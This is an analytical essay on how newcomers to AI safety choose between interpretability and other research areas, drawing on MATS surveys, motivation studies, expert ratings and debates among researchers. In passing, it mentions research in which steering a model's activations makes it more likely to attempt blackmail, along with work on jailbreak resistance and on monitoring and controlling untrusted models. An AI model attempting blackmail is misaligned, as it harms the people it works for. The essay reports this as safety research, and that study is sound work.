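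Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the information about later careers is public. The same records could help distinguish people whom interpretability recruited to AI safety from those it diverted from other safety work. For example, someone could follow the MATS applicants who just missed a place with an interpretability mentor. If most of them went into evaluations or control, that would support the diversion premise. If most left AI safety, that would suggest interpretability had been their reason for coming.

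Such a study would wrongly count as recruits some people who left because the rejection discouraged them. Few applicants fall near any one cutoff, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A commenter who works on ML4Good's bootcamps added that the three best participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other twelve combined, and a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true of a training programme, but it is less convincing for a research subject, because an outstanding mathematician who finds neural networks beautiful and policy dull has many options outside AI safety.

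### Whether people move on

A beginner who picks the wrong subject and changes early has probably lost a few weeks and learned something about the alternatives. Participants in ARENA's spring 2025 course spent four weeks on material that they thought would have taken them about 9.3 weeks to learn alone. Participants in the mid-2026 course gave a similar estimate of 9.6 weeks. These are guesses by people who hadn't tried learning the material alone. On average, the spring 2025 participants' confidence rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 in interpretability and from 3.9 to 7.5 in evaluating language models, though greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater skill.

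Daniel Tan spent six months on mechanistic interpretability, then left because progress was poor and the methods didn't interest him, as he explains in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024). He had done part of Nanda's training at MATS and was about to return there under Owain Evans, whose group mostly studies models through their behaviour. In his case the diversion, if it was one, lasted about half a year, though switching may get harder later.

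Tan doubted that much of that time would carry over. In a comment on the essay, Tan writes of having learned good habits from interpretability, such as not fooling oneself and getting to a first result quickly, but not much about training or evaluating language models or writing code for large experiments. Tan also thought that interpretability researchers could drift into problems that interest only each other and start to see every safety problem as one for interpretability to solve, which would make leaving harder each year. Tan admits that this is based on one person's experience. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thought its skills would transfer, but its members had much more experience and worked at a company that would let them change direction together.

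*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which Nanda presented a team's change of direction, shows that researchers can move to different work without leaving their team or changing its name. Newcomers now have similar freedom. According to *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page describing his training group, projects can involve studying a model's internals or just reading its written reasoning and making careful changes to it. A newcomer can therefore train with the most famous interpretability mentor and do work similar to an evaluation researcher's. MATS also gives the example of Joseph Bloom, now head of model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, who combines interpretability with work on monitoring and on the risk of losing control of AI.

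At least one researcher moved in the other direction, leaving the evaluation organisation METR to work on ambitious interpretability after writing out a comparison of several career options. The researcher rejoined METR in August 2024 and now considers leaving a mistake, though a sensible decision at the time. Interpretability did draw this person away from other safety work, but hardly in the way the comic about the physicist suggests, since the researcher compared the options first.

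These cases show that people can leave interpretability. They are a poor guide to how many do, because people who change direction often write about it, while those who stay have less reason to. Figures on former trainees ought to help, but they record the wrong things. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, 52% of the presentations at MATS featured interpretability, which would be a good starting point for a follow-up. Later surveys tell us about employment instead:

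- In a 2024 survey of alumni, MATS found 49% working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% doing alignment research independently.
- Of those who stayed on after the winter 2023–24 programme for an extension that began in spring 2024, 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had not found a job by that December, according to MATS.
- In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey. MATS reports that at least half of the respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, and warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

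Most of these people have stayed in AI safety, which is encouraging if interpretability recruited them to the field. But none of the figures separates interpretability from other research, so we can't tell whether anyone moved from interpretability to, for example, control. Nanda had mentored roughly 50 people by 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, seven of them were at leading AI companies and several had government or regulatory roles, but the interview doesn't give their research areas either.

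Programmes can also move people between research areas by changing what they offer. For its winter 2025 cohort of about 80, MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research and increased evaluations, oversight and control. If interpretability were the only draw, this cut might have driven applicants away. The 2,200 applications in summer 2026 suggest that it didn't, although interest in AI was growing so quickly that it could have hidden a fairly large loss. A better test would be whether people who applied hoping to do interpretability accepted places in the other areas and were still working in them a year later.

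For someone who is diverted, the length of the stay matters as much as the choice. The loss is half the yearly difference between a and v after six months in interpretability, and three times that difference after three years. Kidd thinks there may be only a few years left before AI matches people at most work, in which case a three-year detour could use up most of the time that matters. MATS could find out how long these detours usually last by asking its alumni what they worked on in each year since they left.

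## Whether interest sustains research careers

Some defenders of the newcomers' choice say that a person who finds interpretability fascinating will do more good there than in a subject they took up out of duty, even if interpretability is crowded. This argument depends on three claims: interested people do better work, they stay longer, and they need to be interested in a subject already when they choose it. Psychologists and economists have tested the first claim quite thoroughly, though rarely on researchers. There is much less evidence for the other two.

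### Better work

Intrinsic motivation is psychologists' term for wanting to do something for its own sake rather than for pay, marks or praise. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined 183 samples, totalling 212,468 people, to see how well intrinsic motivation predicts performance. The average correlation was 0.21, or 0.26 after they corrected for imprecise measurement. If motivation and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58% of people with above-average motivation perform better than average, compared with 42% of the rest.

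Some of the more detailed results support the defenders' view. The correlation was 0.34 in workplaces, and it was higher for the quality of people's work (0.35) than for the quantity (0.26). Financial incentives predicted quantity better than motivation did, but for quality they had a weight of only 0.06, against 0.35 for motivation. Research depends more on good ideas than on the number of experiments, so financial incentives are probably a poor substitute for interest.

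However, more than nine tenths of these people were in schools, and a single study supplied over half of them. Only about 3% of the studies were experiments. In the others, people may have come to enjoy a task because they were good at it, and Cerasoli and colleagues accept that the influence probably runs both ways. The correlation was 0.39 for subjective ratings of performance but 0.26 for objective measures, so the higher figure may partly reflect the good impression that keen people make on those who rate them.

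*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) used US government surveys of people much more like AI safety researchers, 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development in companies. In 2001 they rated the importance of seven job features from 1 to 4. In 2003 they reported how many patent applications had named them as an inventor in the past five years. The average was 3.66, although 40% had none.

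Sauermann and Cohen found that people who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence had more patent applications. Scoring one standard deviation (0.45 points) higher on the combined measure was associated with 19% more applications. Longer hours did not explain this, and the link hardly weakened when they compared people within the same firm. They suspect that motivated people choose better projects or think harder about them, but they had no data to test this.

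Wanting to contribute to society made no significant difference to the number of patents a scientist produced. This seems to support the defenders' suspicion that duty is a weak motive for research, but patent counts don't measure how important the inventions are. A scientist who wanted to help society might have chosen more useful work that produced fewer patents, which is the kind of choice the critics want newcomers to make.

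The study doesn't establish that motives caused the difference. The patents covered five years, about three of them before the 2001 survey, so some people may have developed a taste for challenge after succeeding at it. Sauermann and Cohen checked for this and found no relationship between people's patents and later changes in their motives. They also allowed for the quality of each person's doctoral programme, but that is only a rough measure of ability.

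### How much interest would have to add

The defence from interest needs more than a positive correlation. Suppose the same amount of equally good work is worth r times as much in AI control as in interpretability. A newcomer should then choose interpretability only if they would get more than r times as much done there.

The 19% figure gives a rough guide to a newcomer's choice. Being one standard deviation more interested in interpretability than in AI control would justify choosing it even if AI control were up to 1.19 times as valuable. Two standard deviations would raise that limit to 1.19², or about 1.42. If AI control were twice as valuable, the newcomer would need to be almost four standard deviations more interested in interpretability. On these numbers, interest can settle the choice only when the two fields are close in importance.

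The comparison is imperfect because Sauermann and Cohen measured a general liking for challenge, which AI control might satisfy just as well, rather than interest in a particular subject. But working on an absorbing subject instead of a boring one might affect a person's work by much more than 19%, as Nanda believes it would for him.

### Lower pay for more interesting work

Scientists' job choices are also evidence of how much they value their interests. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) surveyed biologists who were looking for a long-term job, typically as they finished a postdoctoral fellowship. He analysed 66 who had received more than one offer. They had 166 offers between them, 123 of which had enough information to compare salaries.

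When Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, the jobs that allowed scientists to publish their findings paid about 25% less, or about $15,000 a year on an average offer of a little over $60,000. Across all the offers, the two kinds of job paid about the same. But employers who allow publishing also tend to hire stronger scientists, who can command higher salaries, and this can hide the difference in pay.

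Fewer than one in ten of the offers forbade publishing, so the estimate rests on a small number of jobs. The estimate was smaller and only marginally significant when he left out academic posts. Publishing also brings recognition from other scientists, so the discount doesn't reflect curiosity alone. Jobs that let people continue their earlier research also paid less, but that result was less robust.

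If AI safety researchers feel the same way, funders could attract people to less appealing work by paying more. Someone who would accept 25% less for the work they prefer needs about a third more to do the other job. The results on incentives and quality give reason to doubt that those recruits would do equally good work. But in the patent study, people who cared more about salary also had more patent applications, about 16% more for each standard deviation in how much they cared, so caring about money needn't make someone a bad researcher.

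### Staying

None of these figures shows that interested researchers stay longer. Cerasoli and colleagues argue that people who enjoy a task will keep doing it after the rewards stop, and cite a 2008 paper by the psychologist Adam Grant that linked this persistence to better performance at work. Their analysis includes one sample of 140 people from that paper, in which motivation and performance had a correlation of 0.16. But persisting with a task is very different from staying in a research field for ten years.

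A better test would measure newcomers' interest when they enter AI safety and check who is still there several years later. No such study seems to exist. The salary discount is indirect evidence, since people who give up money for a certain kind of work presumably won't leave it for a small raise. But it only reflects what the biologists wanted when they were choosing a job, and some may have regretted their choice within a year.

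The value of a long career also depends on the work itself. Defenders who emphasize long careers therefore have a good argument about people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The argument is poor when applied to people whom interpretability drew away from more valuable work, because the loss grows the longer they stay.

### Two people, one subject

Daniel Tan was enthusiastic when he began the six months in mechanistic interpretability that he describes in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He had heard about a way to trace a model's computations through the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and he became convinced that such methods would eventually explain language models from end to end. He built a tool for displaying the results at a hackathon. During Nanda's training programme at MATS, he and a collaborator tried to extend the method.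 They got some promising results, but Tan concluded that the available autoencoders might not be good enough. Later he looked for the parts of a small model that make it refuse harmful requests, and found little of interest.

Tan gives several reasons for his lack of progress, including a shortage of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but he thinks motivation mattered most. He cared about high-level questions, such as what a model's goals and beliefs are, and was "not frothing with passion" for slightly better ways of handling large matrices. The work he enjoyed most was finding faults in existing interpretability research, and he noted that he could do that in other fields.

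Tan's case is the sort the defenders have in mind, except that the subject he struggled to care about was interpretability. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because his results were disappointing throughout and may have drained his interest. If he had found a clear mechanism for refusal, he might have felt differently about matrices. He was also explaining his motives after deciding to leave, when a person is most likely to remember having been bored.

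One reader who replied to Tan felt almost the opposite. The lowest-level questions excited them, and if allowed, they would try to find the mechanism behind every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model predicts. They also had a tentative idea for a better approach and could not feel "at ease" with AI systems without understanding them much more deeply. This last reason is partly about safety, so it is hard to separate the reader's interest in the work from how important they think it is.

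Tan answered that he had once wanted that depth of understanding too, but had more or less given up on anyone achieving it. He was happy for people with momentum to continue, but thought anyone not heavily invested in interpretability probably shouldn't invest more.

Both of them could sensibly follow their interests, and they would end up doing different work. Interest is therefore a reason to match people to subjects, and it favours interpretability only for people like the reader. Interest may also be a poor guide at the start. If someone had told Tan six months earlier to follow his interests, he would still have gone into interpretability.

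### Whether interest has to come first

A newcomer who isn't fascinated by evaluations or AI control might become interested after doing the work. If this happens often, newcomers lose little by choosing the more important subject and waiting for interest to develop. Choosing a subject out of duty is much riskier if interests are mostly fixed.

Sauermann and Cohen's study of patents has some evidence on how much motives change. They report that 77% of people gave intellectual challenge the same score in 2003 as in 2001. Because most of them chose the highest score, many answers would have matched by chance. Based on the average and spread of the answers, about 64% would have matched even if each person's two answers had been unrelated. A lasting love of challenge is also little evidence of whether someone can learn to enjoy a particular subject.

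In the analysis of 183 samples, groups with a higher average age also had higher intrinsic motivation, with a correlation of 0.42 across 37 studies. Perhaps people learn to like what they do. They may also leave what they dislike, as Tan did, with more chances to do so as they age. The studies compared different groups instead of following the same people, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

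Employers can make work more interesting without changing its subject. Sauermann and Cohen suggest giving researchers more variety and independence, because people who choose their own problems can pick ones that interest them and take credit for solving them. The head of an evaluations team could do this quite easily, for example by letting a newcomer choose which strange behaviour to investigate.

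Dull-sounding work can also turn up surprises. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind read a large collection of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for odd behaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they found the model expressing something like frustration and writing "My trust in reality is fading". Many people who would never volunteer to read training transcripts would want to know why the model wrote that.

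### Limits on curiosity

The DeepMind team agrees that people are often considerably more productive when they find their work exciting and intellectually satisfying, and that curiosity is a powerful source of research ideas. But the team also warns that satisfying problems can be unimportant, and expects curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value justifies because many researchers find it the most appealing kind.

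Their answer is to let researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time and then test what they find. They recommend starting in what they call a robustly useful setting, which resembles future AI systems in important ways and is likely to produce useful results under several views of what matters. Their examples include models that reason in writing, and deception by models that people already use. They exclude toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not carry over to larger systems. Studying a network that adds, as Nanda once did, would need an unusually strong justification.

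The next safeguard is a deadline, and Nanda's team aims for two weeks. Until then, researchers can explore without justifying each step, but every few days they stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. At the deadline they review the project, ideally with someone who isn't working on it. If they have no way to test their findings but want to continue, they set another deadline, though the team advises against doing this more than once. The right length depends on how long the experiments take. With two-week limits, Tan could have tried about 13 directions in his six months.

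Finally, the researchers need a proxy task to check their findings. They can choose it after exploring, and it can be as simple as predicting the effect of changing part of the model. But the team wants the result to mean something outside interpretability. Showing that a change to the model's activations makes it more likely to attempt blackmail is stronger evidence than showing that a feature affects the model and has a plausible label.

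*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how two MATS trainees studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its version from before that training. The biggest differences were at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as ones starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The earlier version could also reconsider fairly well if someone supplied the word "Wait", but it was bad at detecting when to do so. The trainees then built a hybrid in which the earlier model did the writing and the reasoning model controlled when it went back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supported their explanation.

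The trainees seem to have had an enjoyable puzzle and a useful test of their answer. But the team chose this example to illustrate its advice, and nobody has compared researchers who follow these rules with those who don't. A two-week limit could also stop a project just before it would have succeeded. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and Ngo argues this more forcefully. The team's members disagree about how much undirected research to do.

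Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer restrictions. In one project, a MATS trainee and her colleagues spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, really is. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it, and only then turned to practical tests, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind researchers admit that this project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task. They think Lindsey's team can work this freely because it has excellent research taste and early access to new models, where much remains to be discovered.

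Most newcomers have neither advantage. Nanda's team often advises people early in their careers to start with a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then keep it or change it. This gives beginners some direction before they know what will matter. If they can't confirm any findings after several rounds of exploration, the team suggests moving to a project with a fixed goal and returning to exploration with more experience.

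### If only a few years remain

Lasting interest in a field matters less if there isn't much time left to work in it. The DeepMind team is uncertain when AI will match people at most work, but it takes the possibility that this will happen in two to five years seriously enough to favour research that could be useful within that period.

Suppose a newcomer has a 10% chance of leaving each year if they chose a subject they love, and a 25% chance if they chose one out of duty. These rates are invented. The table gives the average number of years they would work before they leave or AI takes over the research.

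| Years until AI takes over | Subject they love | Subject chosen out of duty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

A researcher with 30 years left to work would be justified in choosing a subject they love over one twice as valuable, just because they would stay in it longer. If they had only two years left, that reason would justify the choice only if the other subject were less than about 1.1 times as valuable. The argument for following one's interests developed around ordinary scientific careers, and this part of it is much weaker if careers will be short.

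The claim that interested people do better work applies to short careers too. Waiting for interest to develop also takes up a larger share of a short career. Someone who needs six months to start enjoying AI control would use a quarter of a two-year career, but less than 2% of a 30-year one. So a newcomer who expects a short career should give less weight to whether they will still like the subject in ten years, and more to whether they could do good work in it this year.

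AI may also change which interests are useful before it replaces researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts researchers' ability to hand some investigations to AI agents as progress. Someone who loves working through a network's computations by hand may find agents doing more of that work, while people choose the questions and check the answers. Tan, who would rather look for faults in other people's interpretability research, might enjoy that job more than the reader who wanted to explain every token would.

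## Whether newcomers can judge impact

Defenders also reply that newcomers can't tell which research will reduce the risk from AI, so they may as well work on what they enjoy. Some who say this mean that newcomers reason badly about impact, some that newcomers don't try, and some that nobody can judge impact reliably yet. Newcomers who reason badly can ask someone with better judgement, and those who haven't tried can start. If experts are no better, there is nobody to ask, but it still doesn't follow that enjoyment is a good guide.

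### Trying too hard

Nobody seems to have measured how many newcomers try to compare research areas by impact. Segerie says he hardly tried, while others try so hard that it makes them miserable. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Nanda says he heard that he needed an "inside view", meaning an argument he could follow from reasonable premises to a conclusion about what to work on, without relying on anyone's authority. He thought this meant he had to work out whether AI was really dangerous, and which research was best, before he graduated. People who had thought about these questions for much longer disagreed about the answers. The anxiety almost made him give up on AI safety.

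He took a year out to do three internships, on mathematical theory, on fairness and bias, and on interpretability, and asked the researchers he met how their work would help. He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. He wasn't sure it was the best option, but it excited him and seemed the best bet. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused about the larger questions. He pointed out that a PhD student takes several years to form an independent view of one narrow subject.

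Nanda is not the only person to have struggled with this. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a personal account, edited to help readers understand others in similar situations. One commenter on Segerie's critique was considering more interpretability work and read the essay to see whether it would change their mind, which it mostly didn't. People who write about such decisions have usually thought about them, so these cases don't show what the average newcomer does. But some newcomers clearly do try to judge impact, and telling them to think harder could do harm.

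In September 2025 a recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area. He answered that learning some of the basics was one of the best ways to explore, and that a weekend project would teach people more about whether they wanted to do interpretability than a lot of reading and thinking. He added that trying things out was less helpful for someone whose priority was to think deeply about how research reduces risk. A weekend project can show newcomers that they enjoy interpretability, but it can't show them whether more interpretability researchers are needed.

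### Slow feedback

Nanda has often seen newcomers take up lines of interpretability research that he thinks are no longer productive, because people catching up on the papers may not realise the field has moved on. He also thinks beginners tend to become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one.

Newcomers have trouble judging impact partly because feedback on research choices is slow. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a programmer can usually find out within minutes or hours whether some code works. Learning whether an experiment was well designed may take days or weeks, and learning whether a project was well chosen may take months. He advises beginners to focus on the skills they can learn quickly and rely on a mentor's judgement for the rest.

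It takes even longer to learn whether a whole research area makes AI safer, and the answer may never be clear. If no disaster happens, people will disagree about which research prevented it, or whether any did. Even decades of experience might do little to improve someone's judgement about this. In 2022 Nanda suggested that before deferring to someone, people should ask whether that person would know if they were wrong. He was more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, who find out whether their proofs work. By the same test, an experienced interpretability researcher is a good guide to whether an experiment will succeed, but a much weaker guide to whether the field reduces risk.

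Nanda seems to apply this test to himself. He refuses to say in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, partly because people would give his estimate too much weight. He told 80,000 Hours that being good at interpretability doesn't mean he knows when powerful AI will arrive.

Beginners can also be right. As a student, Nanda couldn't see how some very mathematical safety research would be useful. He says he still can't and thinks his early doubts were right, though people who value that research would say he is still wrong.

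### Disagreement among experts

Experts disagree about impact, as we would expect if nobody can judge it reliably. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided than an outsider might think. For example, seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some modifications, while four expected something quite different. Which kind of AI comes first affects the value of interpretability, because methods for studying today's networks might not work on a very different system.

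The interviewees also disagreed about the field's mistakes. The ones they named included relying too heavily on theoretical argument, neglecting policy, and not thinking independently enough. A handful objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact. The real disagreement was probably wider, since nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early safety organisation that several interviewees criticised.

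A later study, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), allows a more precise comparison. It asked 53 experts to rate the technical research areas they knew about from a list of 105. They scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (importance), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score out of 25.

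| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

Feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability closest to reverse engineering, ranked 60th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. It also had the second-largest disagreement among experts. Seven of them rated its importance, and their scores varied about as much as 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would. The experts agreed much more about validating and applying interpretability methods, which was among the five areas with the most agreement.

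The two kinds of interpretability differ by 0.95 points in rated importance, but with seven or eight raters each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Three experts gave the highest possible importance rating to a mechanistic understanding of how language models reason, which is an ambitious goal. The experts also answered by early March 2025, before Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse engineering.

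Experts can also agree and be wrong. All but one of the 53 experts rated at least one area as both important and tractable. That is encouraging, but they were mainly rating areas in their own expertise, and we would expect the same result if people think well of the fields they work in. Because the experts agree about several areas, the claim that nobody can judge impact overstates how uncertain they are, though it could still be true.

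### Newton and Darwin

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety love to ask how exactly a piece of research will lead to good outcomes, but that "predicting the future is pretty hard". Richard Ngo goes further and thinks that demanding an answer can prevent important discoveries.

In his 2023 reply to Segerie, Ngo argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought safety researchers too often worked backwards from the result they wanted, and too seldom worked forwards from questions on which experiments could give them useful feedback. He made the argument again in 2025, when the DeepMind team explained its new strategy. He wrote that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory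 of change" for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy, presumably out of the same curiosity, and little came of it. To know how well curiosity works as a guide, someone would have to count the curious people who found nothing, and most of them left no trace. Ngo's examples show that a newcomer who can't explain how a project will reduce risk might still be working on something important, but not how often this happens.

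Segerie answered that people could defend almost any research by saying that its benefits are hard to imagine. He thought they could only find out whether a direction was promising by examining its specific difficulties. This is a good objection to someone who treats curiosity as sufficient, but Ngo didn't quite do that. He called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of AI, so even he compared research areas by their likely results when he recommended one.

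Wei Dai, another contributor to the 2025 discussion, agreed that curiosity often drives important science and said it had driven his own work, but he thought it had also driven the AI progress that now worries everyone. He was reluctant to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because without a good strategy they could make things worse overall. He thought some of his own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done net harm.

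Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, whereas the recent growth of neural networks came from putting that aim on hold to pursue measurable scores. On this account, the danger comes from too little curiosity of the right kind. Ngo admitted that such a story is easy to fit to events afterwards. The story also doesn't help a newcomer much, because the people who built large neural networks may have found them as fascinating as interpretability researchers do.

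Dai and Ngo then discussed a more general version of the dispute about newcomers. Dai thinks good strategy takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, but that people are very bad at it. He thinks people could rely on virtues instead when the world changed slowly and they had time to learn from their mistakes, but he doubts that this works when the world changes fast. Ngo replied that people who are bad at something should look for plans that don't depend on it. Both points seem right, because weak judgement is a reason to rely on something else only if that works better.

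Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager at Google DeepMind, disputed Ngo's assumption that safety depends on a great discovery. He argued that anyone who thinks smaller steps could be enough should generally favour them, because most progress happens that way. Shah was defending his own organisation's approach, but his view is useful to newcomers because smaller steps are much easier to judge in advance. A researcher can test whether a new monitor catches more misbehaviour without having to predict a great discovery. If Ngo is right about what safety requires, neither newcomers nor anyone else can judge impact reliably.

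### How unequal the areas are

Suppose a newcomer is choosing between five research areas whose average value is 3, and doesn't know which are better. Suppose they would also get 30% more done in the area that interests them most than in one chosen without regard to interest. The patent study suggests about that large a gain for someone one and a half standard deviations more interested. If interest is unrelated to value, following it yields 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, on average.

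Whether newcomers should try to pick the most valuable area depends on how much the areas differ in value. If the five areas are worth 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, even someone who always identifies the best one gets only 4. That is hardly better than 3.9, and the effort of comparing the areas could easily outweigh the gain, so the defenders are right in this case.

If four areas are instead worth 1 and the fifth is worth 11, the average is still 3, and following interest still yields 3.9. But someone who finds the best area just 35% of the time gets 0.35 × 11 + 0.65 × 1, or 4.5. Picking at random would find it 20% of the time, so even weak judgement beats following interest, as long as it finds the best area more than 29% of the time. Following interest is also a gamble, since it yields 1.3 four times out of five and 14.3 the rest of the time.

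The reply that newcomers judge impact badly is convincing only if the areas are fairly similar in value or newcomers do barely better than chance. Many defenders of following one's interests also believe that a few research directions matter far more than the others, which weakens the reply.

The promise scores from O'Brien and colleagues are a poor measure of how much the areas differ. The highest score, 21.25, is about four and a half times the lowest, 4.67, but an expert who strongly agrees that an area would significantly reduce risk can't rate it above 5 on that question, even if they think it would do a hundred times as much good as another area. The true differences could therefore be much larger. They could also be smaller, because only three or four people rated the areas at the top and bottom of the ranking, and chance pushes small samples towards the extremes. The list also leaves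 out governance, which Segerie considers more urgent than most technical work.

### Four ways to choose

A newcomer who doubts their own judgement can also defer to an experienced researcher, or ask one for a short list of important areas and choose the one they find most interesting.

To compare these options using invented numbers, suppose that an experienced adviser's first choice is the best of the five areas 50% of the time, and the newcomer's is the best 35% of the time. When either is wrong, they pick one of the other four at random. If the adviser names two areas instead, the best one is among them 70% of the time. Choosing the most interesting of five areas raises output by 30%, and choosing the more interesting of two raises it by about half as much, or 15%.

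| Rule | Areas worth 2 to 4 | One area worth 11, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow interest | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Trust one's own estimate | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Defer to the adviser | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Follow interest within the adviser's list | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Choosing by interest works best when the areas are similar in value, and deferring to an adviser works best when one area is far ahead. Choosing from the short list comes second in both cases, which makes it attractive to someone who doesn't know how unequal the areas are. It also offers some protection against bad advice. If the adviser does no better than chance, deferring yields 3 however the value is spread, while choosing from the list yields about 3.5.

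The table treats each newcomer separately, so it makes following interest look better than it would be for the field as a whole. If a hundred people with similar tastes all follow their interests, they will crowd into the same area. Interest can also come late. Nanda wrote that his third internship was in interpretability, but he later told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't massively enjoyed any of the three, and he fell in love with the subject at Anthropic.

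People who rely on their own estimate of impact risk getting it wrong and spending too long on it. Nanda suggests spending about 10% of one's time on big strategic questions in the long run, and more before a major career decision. He thinks accuracy is one of the weaker reasons to form one's own view, because it is usually easy to find someone who knows more. His main reason is motivation, since he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. Knowing why a project matters also helps with the many small decisions in research. He tries hard to form his own views, but defers a lot on big decisions.

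The most obvious problem with deferring to mentors is that they may favour their own field. Even honest mentors may do this, because people who think a subject unimportant tend to leave it or never join. Nanda admits that his enthusiasm for interpretability is "incredibly biased", though he also tells people who care about safety to check whether more neglected areas appeal to them. A newcomer could partly correct for this bias by asking researchers in interpretability and other areas which area they would choose if they had to leave their own. If several of them name AI control, for example, that is better evidence than a recommendation from someone who works on it.

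Many recommendations may together contain very little information. In Nanda's example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob doubts Alice's opinion but joins them because two people now believe it, and Charlie is impressed by all three. A newcomer who meets them hears four opinions, but only Alice has thought about the question. Nanda therefore tries to tell people which beliefs he reached through his own reasoning and which he took from others.

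He also argues for committing to one person's view even when it is probably wrong. If ten good safety researchers all believe different things, a newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each a 10% chance of being right. But the newcomer would get much more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views than by hedging between all ten. This works well for the field if different newcomers pick different researchers. If they all pick the most famous one, there is a 90% chance that none of them is working on the right problem. O'Brien and colleagues similarly worry that new entrants will follow the most visible labs and crowd out less publicised but more valuable work.

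One weakness of choosing by interest from a screened list is that interpretability would often have been on the list. The experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 named it as one of the directions that excited them most. A newcomer who asked them for important areas and then chose the most fascinating one could have spent 2024 improving the fidelity scores of sparse autoencoders. A list based on the 2025 survey would have been more helpful if it had divided interpretability into its parts. It would have kept testing and applying interpretability methods but dropped feature and circuit analysis, so a newcomer who loved the subject could have stayed in it and chosen a different project.
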